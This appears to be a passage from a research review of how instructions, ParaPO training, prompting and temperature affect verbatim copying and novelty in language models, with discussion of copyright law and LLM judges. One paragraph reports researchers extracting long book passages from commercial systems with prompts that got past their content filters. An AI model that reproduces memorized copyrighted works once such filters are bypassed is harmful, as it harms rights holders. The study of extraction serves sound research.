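ParaPO trained the model only on web pages, but copying from books fell by nine-tenths. The model can't have learned to avoid those books one by one, so it must have learned to avoid something that memorized passages have in common. Unlearning with negative preference optimization stopped the model from copying the targeted books but didn't reduce copying in creative writing.

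The random-segment row is a control that the researchers built in the same way, but from passages they had not selected for being memorized. It achieved about half of the full method's reduction in creative writing and about three-quarters on web text. Much of ParaPO's effect is therefore unrelated to memorization. One likely cause is style, because all the paraphrases came from a single assistant model, and learning to prefer them moves a model away from typical web prose.

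For books, the control achieved only about a fifth of the reduction. This is the strongest evidence that the model recognizes memorized text, since style alone evidently wasn't enough. The researchers suggest that a model has difficulty learning to prefer one version of a text over another unless it has memorized one of them. When it has, lowering the probability of memorized text is an easy way to reduce the loss.

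The researchers also measured how probable the model found text from 10,000 documents that they hadn't used for training, before and after ParaPO. Most snippets barely changed, but many of the most probable ones became noticeably less probable. The researchers interpret this as a selective effect on text that the model had probably memorized, but they inferred memorization from the high probability itself. The model may instead have learned to avoid any predictable text, including clichés and routine code. A slight flattening of all its probabilities would also produce a similar pattern, because the highest ones can fall the most. A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing memorized passages with equally probable passages that the model had never seen.

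ParaPO reduced long matches with existing text much more than short ones. In Tulu's speeches, the share of 11-word runs found in the Pile fell from 16.8 to 10.6 percent, while the share of 5-word runs stayed at 98.4 percent. In stories, the share of 11-word runs fell from 7.5 to 3.8 percent and the share of 5-word runs from 97.4 to 97.0 percent. The researchers speculate that the model starts to copy and then departs from the source once it has written a long stretch of memorized text. If so, the model can detect that it is copying only after it has written several words of the passage.

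The numbers can be explained in other ways. Nearly all 5-word runs in ordinary English occur somewhere in the Pile, so a model can't lower its 5-word score much. A tendency to deviate that is the same at every word also reduces long runs more than short ones. Suppose the chance of continuing a copy at each word falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The chance of copying 5 words in a row then falls from 95 to 77 percent, and the chance of copying 11 falls from 90 to 57 percent, although the model is no more likely to deviate at the tenth word than at the second. Plotting the chance of leaving the source against the number of words already copied would show whether the model responds to the length of the copy.

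So *ParaPO* makes it likely that a model's internal activity contains some sign of memorization, and that a short round of training can teach the model to use that sign when following a system prompt. The plain instruction's weak effect on creative writing suggests that models mostly don't do this without such training. This evidence comes from two fixed prompts and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models memorize more, but they may also be better at applying vague rules, and the experiments don't show which matters more.

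ParaPO also had less effect on copying that doesn't repeat exact words. On the COPYBENCH tests, training without system prompts reduced the share of Tulu's stories with a copied plot from 2.0 to 1.2 percent, but the share with copied characters rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.4 percent. In the literal test, the score for the closest match to an original dropped from a perfect 1.00 to 0.46. This is encouraging for the worst case, but it compares only one output from before training with one from after.

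### What stays in the weights

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the memorized text remains. Even ParaPO's training mostly hides the text instead of removing it. The trained Tulu recalled 10.5 percent of the requested quotations under one prompt and 27.5 percent under the other, with the same weights. Lemley and Cooper consider it very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to remove a work from a model completely, and warn that attempts can damage its other abilities.

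This may matter in law even if no user sees the passage. US copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. If a model's weights meet that definition, the model is an infringing copy unless a defense such as fair use applies, and everyone who downloads an open model makes another copy. No US court had decided this question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, but that decision is under appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

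Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to ask how easily someone can extract a work from a model. A court would probably find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, which the model reproduces the same way every time, but not a copy of *Sandman Slim*.

The hard cases are works that appear only once in, say, a thousand attempts. If the model already stored that one output, it is difficult to explain why it did not also store the other 999, and by that reasoning it would have to contain more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper compare this to Microsoft Word, which can produce any novel, but only if somebody types it. They hold this view tentatively. An output with a probability of one in a thousand can still be far more probable than any alternative, and a method that searches for the most probable text may find it every time.

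A system prompt does not affect that test, but it could matter under a separate rule that courts disregard trivial copying. Courts consider how noticeable the copy is, and one excused a film that showed a copyrighted pinball machine in the background of a scene. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts might likewise treat a memorized work as trivial if a product's safeguards make it very hard to extract, though they acknowledge that this would extend existing doctrine.

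An instruction alone would be a weak safeguard against extraction. Lemley and Cooper cite experiments from 2026 in which Ahmed and colleagues, including Cooper, extracted long passages of books from four commercial systems, getting past content filters in every case. The researchers needed prompts designed to defeat the safeguards of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. An instruction offers no protection against extraction from an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

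## Originality against quality

An instruction that reduces copying without eliminating it may also make the answers worse. Aerni and colleagues didn't grade the answers in their test, and *ParaPO*'s quality scores for the plain instruction appear to duplicate the scores without it. The most detailed evidence comes from research on a related request, which asks models for text that is both unusual and good.

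### Originality, quality and novelty

Originality is the share of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data. Quality is how well the output does what the user asked, regardless of where the words came from. Novelty requires both, and Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measure it as the harmonic mean of the other two:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

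Suppose a user asks for a poem about a ruined statue and gets a string of random words. Hardly any six-word run in it has appeared before, so it scores as original, but it is useless as a poem. Another model returns all of Shelley's "Ozymandias". A judge who doesn't recognize the poem will give it top marks, even though it is copied. The table gives invented scores for these outputs and two others.

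| Output | Originality | Quality | Ordinary average | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| "Ozymandias", copied whole | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A fair new poem | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Ozymandias", closely reworded | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

An ordinary average would rate the first two outputs nearly as high as the new poem of fair quality. The harmonic mean gives them zero, because a high score on one measure can't make up for a zero on the other.

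Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a close paraphrase of the training data, such as the reworded poem, counts as unseen. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a text is novel only if neither its wording nor its meaning repeats the training data. *Death of the Novel(ty)*, which draws on 8,618 annotations by expert writers, points out that an expression can contain unseen n-grams without making sense. The separate quality score is meant to cover that problem.

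### Story endings, lines of poetry and foggy goggles

Padmakumar and colleagues tested OLMo and Pythia, two families of open models whose training data anyone can search. They used 250 prompts for each of three tasks and collected one output per prompt from each model:

- For story endings, the model continued a story in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand.
- For poetry, it wrote a single line to order, such as a line about "ray" that ends in "sea".
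- For creative tool use, it solved a practical problem with an odd set of objects. In one problem, a diver's goggles keep fogging up, and the objects include a beach towel, a shower cap and a bottle of hand soap.

GPT-4o graded each output on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score between 0 and 1. Its grades agreed moderately well with those of human graders. Stories earned points for relevance, coherence, plot and character development, grammar, and a logical ending. One solution to the goggles problem got 1 out of 5 because it relied on the soap, even though the bottle in the problem was empty. The grading instructions did not mention copying.

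The researchers calculated originality for runs of four, five and six words, because nearly all shorter runs appear in the training data and nearly all longer ones don't. A six-word run is about 35 characters, well below the 50 needed to count toward the overlap rate, so this measure reflects common phrasing far more than long copies.

### Asking for novelty and denial prompting

The researchers tried two kinds of prompt on OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model in the study trained to follow instructions. In the first, which they call asking for novelty, they describe the task, give tips for writing something rare and good, and tell the model to think before it answers.

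Denial prompting uses the same text over three rounds. After each round, GPT-4o lists the main ideas in the output, such as the themes of a story, the metaphor in a poem or the steps of a solution. The next prompt forbids these ideas, and the list of forbidden ideas grows each round.

The table gives the average scores, with originality calculated for six-word runs.

| Task | Measure | Plain request | Asking | Denial |
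|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Quality | 0.852 | 0.780 | 0.738 |
| Stories | Originality | 0.680 | 0.694 | 0.730 |
| Poetry | Quality | 0.617 | 0.591 | 0.591 |
| Poetry | Originality | 0.866 | 0.896 | 0.899 |
| Tool use | Quality | 0.620 | 0.548 | 0.555 |
| Tool use | Originality | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.780 |

Story endings became somewhat more original but clearly worse. Denial prompting lowered their quality by about half a point on the five-point scale. Of the 95 six-word runs in a 100-word ending, about 26 would be familiar with denial prompting instead of 30, while asking for novelty would remove only one familiar run.

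The trade-off was better for poetry, where the apparent loss of quality may be due to chance. If individual scores typically vary by a quarter of the scale, the difference between two averages of 250 scores each has a standard error of about 0.02. The drop for poetry was 0.026, barely larger than that, while the drops for stories were three to five times as large.

For tool use, the prompts lowered quality without increasing originality. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that degenerate outputs are the cause, and their examples support this. Asked how to get a pocket knife out of a narrow crevice, the model repeated the problem, listed the tools twice and requested an answer. Some of the poetry was strained instead. For a line ending in a rhyme for "bristling", the model used "blistling" and added a note explaining that it had made the word up.

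Denial prompting has one advantage over an originality instruction, because the prompt specifies exactly what to avoid. The model still doesn't always comply. In the paper's example, the model had to write a line about doubt, and its first attempt contrasted doubt with a light in the dark. The next prompt banned that metaphor, but the model used it again in the second poem, where the sun drives away shadows, and in the third, where hope shines like a beacon in the night.

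*Gap Detection* (2026) describes a related method in which a program finds 12 words typical of earlier answers and the sentence patterns that recur in them, then instructs GPT-4o-mini to avoid both. Afterwards, it checks whether the finished sentence is still too close in meaning to the earlier ones. The paper acknowledges that a sentence can pass these checks without being accurate or striking readers as creative.

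### What the combined score hides

For stories, the averages in the table give a novelty of

2 × 0.680 × 0.852 / (0.680 + 0.852) = 0.756

for the plain request, and 0.734 for both asking and denial prompting. The paper's own figure for the plain request is slightly lower, at 0.744, because the researchers calculated novelty for each output first and then took the average.

It matters whether scores are averaged before or after they are combined, because the harmonic mean penalizes outputs with unequal scores. Suppose one story scores 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for originality, and another scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their novelty scores are 0.57 and 0.64, which average 0.61. Averaging first gives 0.75 for quality and 0.65 for originality, which combine to 0.70, because it hides the imbalance within each story. Averaging first can overstate the average novelty score but never understate it.

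Calculating the combined score from averages can also get the direction of a change wrong. For poetry, the averages imply that asking for novelty lowered the score from 0.721 to 0.712, but the paper reports a rise of 0.003 for asking and 0.008 for denial prompting, neither statistically significant. Originality and quality must have become more balanced within individual poems. A likely reason is that the model often wrote several lines with these prompts, although the task called for one, and a longer verse is less likely to consist entirely of familiar phrases.

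The paper gives one such verse as a success. The request was for a line about "heart" ending in "dove". The plain answer, "She gave her heart and got a dove", meets both conditions and has a novelty score of 0.38. When asked for novelty, the model wrote a longer verse that ends in "wide" and contains the non-word "lowve". This verse scored 0.81, so the judge must have rated its quality at 0.68 or higher.

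Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that both prompts improved novelty for stories and poetry and significantly reduced it for tool use. For stories, the result depends on the length of the runs. The next table shows the effect of asking for novelty, with the combined scores calculated from the averages.

| Length of run | Originality, plain | Originality, asking | Novelty, plain | Novelty, asking |
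|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| 5 words | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.564 | 0.568 |
| 6 words | 0.680 | 0.694 | 0.756 | 0.734 |

The paper's own scores also show gains for the shorter runs, with a significant gain of 0.019 at four words and a gain of 0.003 at five. At six words, the same stories probably show a loss.

This happens because the harmonic mean is more sensitive to the lower score. A small gain in originality counts (quality / originality)² times as much as an equal gain in quality. That ratio is about 25 with four-word runs, so the drop in quality barely affects the combined score. With six-word runs, it is about 1.6. I would go by the separate scores, which show that the stories got worse.

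Many people generate several drafts and keep the best one, so the novelty of the top tenth of outputs matters more to them than the average. Measured on six-word runs, that novelty fell with both prompts on all three tasks, by up to 0.04.

### Moving along the frontier or shifting it

A chart of originality against quality can show each setting of a model as a point. The points that no other point beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, along which more originality means lower quality. A prompt that makes stories more original but less good moves the model along this frontier. A real improvement shifts the frontier, so that users can have more of one without losing any of the other.

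Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that prompts barely shift the frontier, but larger models and post-training (the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant) do shift it. The table shows how much quality and originality changed on each task, again for six-word runs.

| Change | Stories | Poetry | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B to 7B: quality | +0.152 | −0.006 | +0.180 |
| OLMo 1B to 7B: originality | −0.012 | +0.042 | +0.008 |
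| Post-training of OLMo 7B: quality | +0.086 | +0.223 | +0.162 |
| Post-training of OLMo 7B: originality | +0.061 | +0.297 | +0.034 |

Post-training improved all six scores. The larger model was much better at stories and tool use, and about equally original. The paper states that the larger OLMo model was also more novel on every task and at every run length, but in its own results, novelty for poetry with six-word runs fell from 0.361 to 0.319.

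For tool use, the plain request did better than the prompts on both originality and quality, so the prompts moved the model behind the frontier rather than along it.

Prompting with highly novel examples worked better than the long list of tips, which made the output worse. The researchers gave the base model OLMo-7B five sample answers from the top tenth for novelty instead of five random ones. Quality rose by 0.015 and originality by 0.045 for poetry, and by 0.022 and 0.013 for tool use. Stories hardly changed. The gains are small, and since the researchers had selected the samples partly for quality, the model may just have had better answers to imitate.

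A prompt can only select from what a model can already write, and unusual text may be harder to write well. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) found a similar trade-off in the content of essays. In tests on 1,375 essays by people and 1,000 by AI models, quality and the rarity of an essay's claims had a correlation of −0.67. According to the paper, this is because a coherent argument is easier to build from widely accepted claims. The AI essays had almost perfect quality scores, but their claims were about a fifth as rare as those in the human essays. If the correlation pools both groups, part of it reflects this difference between people and models.

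In October 2025 the researchers revised their paper as *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adding a third family of models, OLMo-2, and better judgments of quality. They still found that prompting affected novelty much less than model size or post-training did, and that it often raised originality but lowered quality. The conference version extends the comparison of model sizes to 32 billion parameters.

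The April version concluded that text from language models is less novel than human writing, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the story endings used for comparison. The revision limits this conclusion to some base models.

*ParaPO* supports the point about post-training with a measure closer to copying. In creative writing, the finished assistant Tulu 3 8B copied half as much as its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its average score for knowledge and reasoning was 12 points higher. Further training on a mixture of nine parts paraphrase pairs to one part ordinary preference data, with no system prompt, reduced copying by almost another fifth, while the score for everyday answers rose slightly, from 32.8 to 34.1. So less copying doesn't have to mean worse answers, at least for a developer who can retrain the model.

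### Raising the temperature

Operators who can't retrain a model can often still change its temperature, which controls how randomly it samples tokens. At temperature T, a token with original probability pᵢ gets the new probability

pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. Unlikely words and unfamiliar n-grams therefore become more common.

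Padmakumar and colleagues varied the temperature of the base model OLMo-7B. These are the results for stories, with six-word runs:

| Temperature | Quality | Originality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.528 | 0.598 |
| 0.75 | 0.786 | 0.572 | 0.645 |
| 1.0 | 0.766 | 0.619 | 0.662 |
| 1.5 | 0.564 | 0.731 | 0.583 |
| 2.0 | 0.284 | 0.803 | 0.354 |

Originality kept rising with temperature, but quality fell sharply above 1. Novelty, which depends on both, peaked at a temperature of 1 for stories and tool use and at 1.5 for poetry, so no single setting was best for all three tasks.

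Up to a temperature of 1, raising the temperature made stories more original with less loss of quality than either prompt. Going from 0.75 to 1 raised originality by 0.047 and lowered quality by 0.020. Denial prompting raised originality by about the same amount but lowered quality by 0.114. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested temperature on the base model and the prompts on the assistant. Aerni and colleagues found almost no difference in overlap between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, so a change that reduces familiar six-word runs may do little to reduce longer matches.

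A very high temperature would also break up long copies. If each token in a memorized 50-token passage has a probability of 0.999 and only one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of reproducing the whole passage from 95 to about 21 percent. But this setting also disrupts names, numbers and function calls, and the stories it produced were close to worthless.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, also note that higher temperatures can make text less coherent. They propose to reward originality and value together during training. For a request z and an output x, their score is

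score = λᵥ log p(z | x) − λₒ log p(x | z)

The first term is high if a reader could guess the request from the output, and the second is high if the model was unlikely to write that output. The weights λᵥ and λₒ set how much each term counts. Random words score low on the first term because they could be a response to any request.

A memorized passage should score low on originality, even if the model rarely begins it, because Franceschelli and Musolesi average the probabilities over all tokens. Once the model has started such a passage, nearly every token is close to certain. They report that training with their score improved both value and originality in tasks that included poetry and mathematics problems.

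### From a request for novelty to a ban on copying

All the prompts in *Beyond Memorization* asked for novelty and also warned the model against relying too much on n-grams or patterns from its training data. The poetry prompt also told it to "avoid using verbatim phrases from your training data". The results are therefore somewhat closer to a test of an originality instruction than the phrase "asking for novelty" suggests.

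The prompts contained much more than the demand for originality. The tool-use prompt had five headings of advice, from divergent thinking to the laws of physics. A seven-billion-parameter model may have lost track of the actual problem, which would explain why it responded to one problem by asking for an answer. The researchers compared the long prompts only with the plain request, so they could not tell how much of the loss of quality came from the demand for originality. That would have required a prompt of the same length without the demand.

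A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares the quality of ordinary answers with and without an explicit ban on copying. The closest is *ParaPO*, where everyday answers scored much lower under "Copying: No" than under "Copying: Yes", but only in a model trained on those two prompts.

A plain ban on copying will probably reduce quality less than a request for novelty, because the model doesn't have to change its ideas. If 15 percent of an answer matches existing text, the model has to reword only that part, and most prose can be worded equally well in several ways. So far, quality has dropped mainly in quotations and factual answers.

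Rewording does more harm in instructions and reference texts than in creative writing. If a user asks how to reset a router, a model would normally write "Press and hold the reset button for ten seconds," a sentence found on thousands of web pages. A model told to avoid existing text might write "Keep the recessed switch depressed for a sixth of a minute," which is original but harder to understand. Models also copy most in tutorials and encyclopedia articles, so a ban would force the most rewording where standard wording is most useful. Two of the three tasks in *Beyond Memorization* are writing stories and poems, which can't be used to measure how much quality would be lost in these texts.

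A direct test would need relatively few answers. A researcher could have a model answer 1,000 prompts twice, once under a ban and once under a neutral prompt of the same length. This would reliably detect a quality drop of about 0.03 on the same scale, assuming that scores vary as much as supposed above. Detecting a halved rate of very long copies takes about 300 times as many answers.

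## Whether the results hold across models, tasks and judges

Tests of instructions not to copy used different models, tasks and measures, and some of their results seem to conflict. In the sharpest case, the same originality instruction more than halved the overlap rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 models but barely changed the creative writing of Tulu 3 8B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Effect sizes side by side

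The table shows the main results as percentages. The Llama 3.1 figures come from Aerni and colleagues, the Tulu 3 figures from *ParaPO*, the OLMo figures from Padmakumar and colleagues, and the Llama 2 figures from Wei and colleagues. The two rows on novels come from Chen and colleagues.

| Model | Instruction | Task | Measure | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (three sizes) | Originality | 11 writing tasks | Overlap rate | 16 | 6 | −63% |
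| Tulu 3 8B | Originality | Stories, poems, speeches | 11-grams found in the Pile | 8.7 | 8.4 | −3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Originality | Continuing web pages | Extraction ratio | 19.9 | 16.0 | −20% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Originality | Quoting on request | Correct quotations | 28.0 | 17.3 | −38% |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Asking for novelty | Story endings | Familiar 6-word runs | 32.0 | 30.6 | −4% |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | Asking for novelty | Poetry | Familiar 6-word runs | 13.4 | 10.4 | −22% |
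| OLMo 7B Instruct | Asking for novelty | Tool use | Familiar 6-word runs | 21.9 | 22.6 | +3% |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | Copyright | Continuing novels | Near-copies | 10.5 | 11.0 | +5% |
| Tulu 2 70B | Copyright | Continuing novels | Near-copies | 1.0 | 0.7 | −30% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Copyright | News in the prompt | Win rate | 25.4 | 59.1 | +33.7 points |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Copyright | News in the prompt | Win rate | 15.9 | 28.4 | +12.5 points |
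| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | Copyright | Memorized news | Win rate | 19.6 | 54.1 | +34.5 points |

A higher win rate means less copying. The win-rate rows give the change in points because a win rate depends on the rival methods, so a relative change would mean little.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (*AI as Humanity's Salieri*, 2024) added encouragements such as "be bold and creative" to requests for passages of a novel. The originality of ChatGPT's answers hardly differed between prompts, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.23). This result is not in the table because it comes without exact values.

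### Why Llama 3.1 changed more than Tulu

*ParaPO* uses Aerni and colleagues' system prompt word for word, so wording can't explain the conflict. Tulu doesn't simply ignore system prompts either, since the same prompt cut its correct quotations by more than a third.

The instruction could have worked much better on some kinds of task than on others. Of the eleven tasks in the Llama test, four were creative, four expository and three argumentative. Suppose that each group counts for a third of the average and that the creative tasks started at an overlap rate of 5 percent. If the rate in the other two groups fell by 70 percent, the overall mean would fall from 16 to 6 percent without any change in creative writing. That is an extreme case, but the published averages don't rule it out.

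Tulu's score of 8.7 is the plain average of 7.5 for stories, 1.8 for poems and 16.8 for speeches, so speeches account for almost two-thirds of it. *ParaPO* took these tasks from Lu and colleagues, whose prompts supply the first sentence of an existing novel, poem or speech. That sentence may lead a model to reproduce the original text, which a request for a satire about bad coffee would not do.

The measures also differ, but this probably doesn't explain much. Eleven words are about 65 characters, so a match of nine or ten words counts toward the overlap rate but not the 11-gram score. If an instruction made a model 5 percent less likely to continue a copy at each word, 63 percent of nine-word copies and 57 percent of eleven-word copies would remain. The 11-gram score should then fall slightly more than the overlap rate. It would fall less only if the instruction mainly broke up matches of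 nine or ten words, which might happen if many of those are stock phrases. If the software counted tokens instead of words, the thresholds are nearly the same, because 11 tokens are about eight words by Cooper's ratio of 50 tokens to 37 words.

The instruction may also have had less copying to remove in Tulu, because training may already have removed the phrases that are easiest to avoid. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 17.3 on the creative tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, lowered the score to 15.0, and later training on preferences and rewards lowered it to 8.7.

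However, a low starting rate can't be the whole explanation. On web pages, Tulu's rate started at 19.9 and fell by only a fifth. Among the models Aerni and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Opus had the highest overlap rate without a system prompt, yet the Claude models improved less than the Llama models.

The Llama figure is also an average over models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and only the smallest is closely related to Tulu. The average could be 6 percent even if the smallest model's overlap rate fell only from 16 to 12 percent, as long as the rates of the two larger models fell to 3 percent each.

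Unrecognized refusals could have inflated the drop. The refusal filter checks for a short list of openings, which includes "I can't assist" but not "I can't help", so an answer that began "I can't help" would count as a highly original tutorial. Llama had little reason to refuse such harmless requests, so unrecognized refusals probably explain only a small part of the drop.

The difference in tasks is the best-supported explanation so far for why the results vary. Different studies tested Tulu, OLMo and ChatGPT, and telling these models not to copy made little difference when the task was fiction. OLMo's poetry is a partial exception, though its longer verses probably account for some of the gain.

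### An experiment that would separate the causes

A researcher could settle most of this by testing three models derived from Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's assistant, the finished Tulu, and a version of Tulu with only supervised fine-tuning. Each model would answer both sets of prompts, with and without the originality instruction. That makes twelve groups, or about 13,000 answers at the 1,100 per group that Aerni and colleagues used. The researcher would then score every answer with both measures against the same reference corpus.

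If Meta's assistant also barely changed on stories, poems and speeches, the cause would be the task. If it improved on them and Tulu didn't, the cause would be either post-training or the starting rate. The half-finished Tulu helps distinguish post-training from the starting rate, because it has Tulu's early training but still copies at nearly the base model's rate. A large drop in its creative score would point to the starting rate. If the overlap rate fell much more than the 11-gram score for the same answers, the cause would be the measure.

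To further check the role of the starting rate, a researcher could sort the prompts by how much copying they produce without the instruction, then compare the models on prompts with similar rates. This would require one set of answers for sorting and a fresh set for measuring. Otherwise, prompts that happened to produce a lot of copying the first time would seem to improve the second time, even if the instruction had no effect.

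### The copyright instruction at two model sizes

With news articles in the prompt, the copyright instruction raised the win rate of Llama 2 7B Chat by 33.7 points and that of the 70B model by 12.5. For books, the gains were 19.7 and 8.1 points. The 70B model's smaller gains do not necessarily mean that larger models obey such instructions less.

The scoring makes this weak evidence. Wei and colleagues compared four methods, including no defense. In each of the four tests with the text in the prompt, the four win rates add up to between 176 and 178 percent, so one method can hardly gain unless another loses. Between the 7B and the 70B model, the two methods that interfere with token choice gained a combined 39 points on news, while the instruction and no defense lost a combined 40.

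One of those rivals, random noise, wins by garbling the output, and it cut the 70B model's score on factual questions by 80 percent, compared with 65 percent for the 7B model. The instruction's win rate of 28.4 percent on the 70B model is an average over three rivals. If the instruction lost every comparison with the other two methods, it could have won as many as 85 percent of its comparisons with using no defense at all. Comparing the number of copied words with and without the instruction would avoid this problem.

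Results for other models don't show a consistent effect of size either. The instruction hardly helped Gemma 2 9B, which is close in size to the smaller Llama, while the originality instruction worked well on the Llama 3.1 models, one of which has 405 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also did not test the 70B model on memorized text.

The smaller Llama may simply have refused more often. The instruction lowered the 7B model's score from 6.3 to 5.6 on MT-Bench, a set of everyday questions whose answers are graded out of ten by a language model, while the 70B model went from 7.1 to 7.2. A model that becomes more cautious in general would lose points on harmless questions and gain them when asked for forbidden articles. But the margins of error are about half a point or more, so the drop could be chance. Measurements of how a copyright instruction affects ordinary answers are rare, though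 this instruction forbids infringement and doesn't mention copying as such.

### How far the LLM judge agreed with people

The evidence that asking for novelty makes stories worse depends on GPT-4o's grades. To check those grades, Padmakumar and colleagues had two computer science doctoral students grade 50 items per task, using the same instructions as GPT-4o. They report Pearson correlations, where 1 means two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

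| Task | Student and student | Judge and students' average | Limit for a perfect judge | Variation shared with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 37% |
| Stories | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 28% |
| Tool use | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 38% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Even a perfect judge couldn't match the students' average exactly, because that average contains the students' own errors. If the students correlate at r, a standard formula gives the limit as

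√(2r / (1 + r))

The judge's correlation with the students' average is far below this limit on all three tasks, so noise in the students' grades explains only a little of the disagreement. The last column is the square of that correlation, which is the share of the variation in the students' average that the judge's grades account for. For stories, 72 percent of the variation is left unexplained. With only 50 items, the true correlation for stories could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

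A judge this imprecise can still detect a difference between two averages because random errors largely cancel out over 250 stories, but a bias would remain. If GPT-4o scored unusual wording lower, it would mark down the stories written under the novelty prompts however good they were, and a correlation can't show this. The check apparently used items from the original datasets, so it included no answers written under those prompts. The paper also names both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the judge in this check.

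The students were not literary experts, and they followed a rubric based on relevance, coherence and grammar. Their agreement with the model therefore doesn't show whether either can recognize good writing.

### What professional writers marked

*Death of the Novel(ty)*, published in September 2025, asked experts instead. Its researchers recruited 26 professional writers, partly through mailing lists of leading US graduate creative writing programs and partly through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Each batch of ten passages took the writers two to three hours and paid about $100.

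Half of the 100 passages in the main study were fiction from the *New Yorker*, each about 400 words long. OLMo 7B and the newer OLMo-2 32B wrote 25 passages each from summaries of the human ones. The researchers split the passages into short expressions at the punctuation marks and highlighted about half of these expressions. Three writers marked whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, fitted its context, and was novel, meaning unusual, surprising or otherwise original. An expression counted as creative only if the same writer answered yes to all three questions.

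Separately, the researchers measured how unfamiliar each expression was in the model's training data. For each word, they found the longest run of preceding words that occurs in that data and calculated how often this word comes next:

P(word) = count(run followed by word) / count(run)

They combined these probabilities into a perplexity for the expression. A high value means the words rarely follow one another in the training data.

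Unfamiliar expressions were more likely to be creative, and an increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity nearly doubled the odds. About 91 percent of the ratings for the most unfamiliar quarter of expressions did not mark them as creative, but a high percentage was expected because the writers marked only 7 percent of all expressions as novel. It is more informative that a quarter of the creative expressions were more familiar than average. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which is made of quite ordinary word sequences.

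The writers often disagreed about which expressions were creative, so one expert's opinion of a sentence is a poor guide to another's. The paper reports an agreement score of 0.78 for novelty, where 1 is perfect, but two readers who each marked 7 percent of expressions at random would score 0.74. They would agree on 87 percent of the expressions, mostly by leaving the same ones unmarked. Among the most unfamiliar expressions, 9 percent of the individual ratings were "creative", and 21 percent of the expressions received that rating from at least one writer. The second figure would have been 9 percent if the writers had agreed perfectly and about 24 percent if they had chosen independently.

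The clearest result for originality instructions is that unfamiliar expressions fitted their context as well as familiar ones in human writing, but less well in writing by OLMo and OLMo-2. Each standard deviation of unfamiliarity lowered the odds that an expression fitted by about 16 percent for OLMo and about 38 percent for OLMo-2. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 showed a similar tendency in a follow-up with five passages each, but it was not statistically significant. One of the GPT-5 expressions that did not fit described a character praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

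The researchers didn't ask any model to be more original. Still, their result supports the lower grades OLMo's stories received under the novelty prompts, because human experts found the same weakness in the same family of models without relying on GPT-4o.

### Language models as close readers

*Death of the Novel(ty)* also tested whether language models could find the expressions the writers had marked. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of a model's selections that were correct with the share of the writers' selections that the model found. Given a few examples, GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 for novel expressions, compared with 9.6 for random selection. For expressions that didn't fit their context, it scored 13.5, compared with 2.3 for random selection. Versions of Claude and Gemini did about as well.

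A score of 41 is better than it sounds, because the writers agreed so little that no reader could have matched them all. A fairer target than 100 would be the score that one writer's selections get against the others'. The low score for ill-fitting expressions matters more here, because an instruction that forces unusual wording would cause this kind of error, and a model used as a judge would miss most of it.

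The researchers then had GPT-5 identify novel and ill-fitting expressions in 450 pairs of passages in which trained writers and language models had imitated famous authors. Experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novel expressions, and a score based only on unfamiliar n-grams predicted their preferences almost as well. The number of ill-fitting expressions GPT-5 found did not predict the experts' choices, but in a separate set of comparisons, ordinary users tended to prefer passages with fewer of them. An LLM judge may therefore be a reasonable substitute for the general public but a worse one for editors.

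### Post-training and the choice of reference corpus

Two studies disagree about whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes its writing more original. Padmakumar and colleagues found that it raised the originality of OLMo 7B on all three tasks. Lu and colleagues found that it lowered originality by 30.1 percent on average. Their measure, the Creativity Index, adds up a series of scores:

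Creativity Index = Σ uniq(n), over all n from a chosen minimum upward

Here uniq(n) is the share of words in a text that are not part of any run of n or more words found in the corpus.

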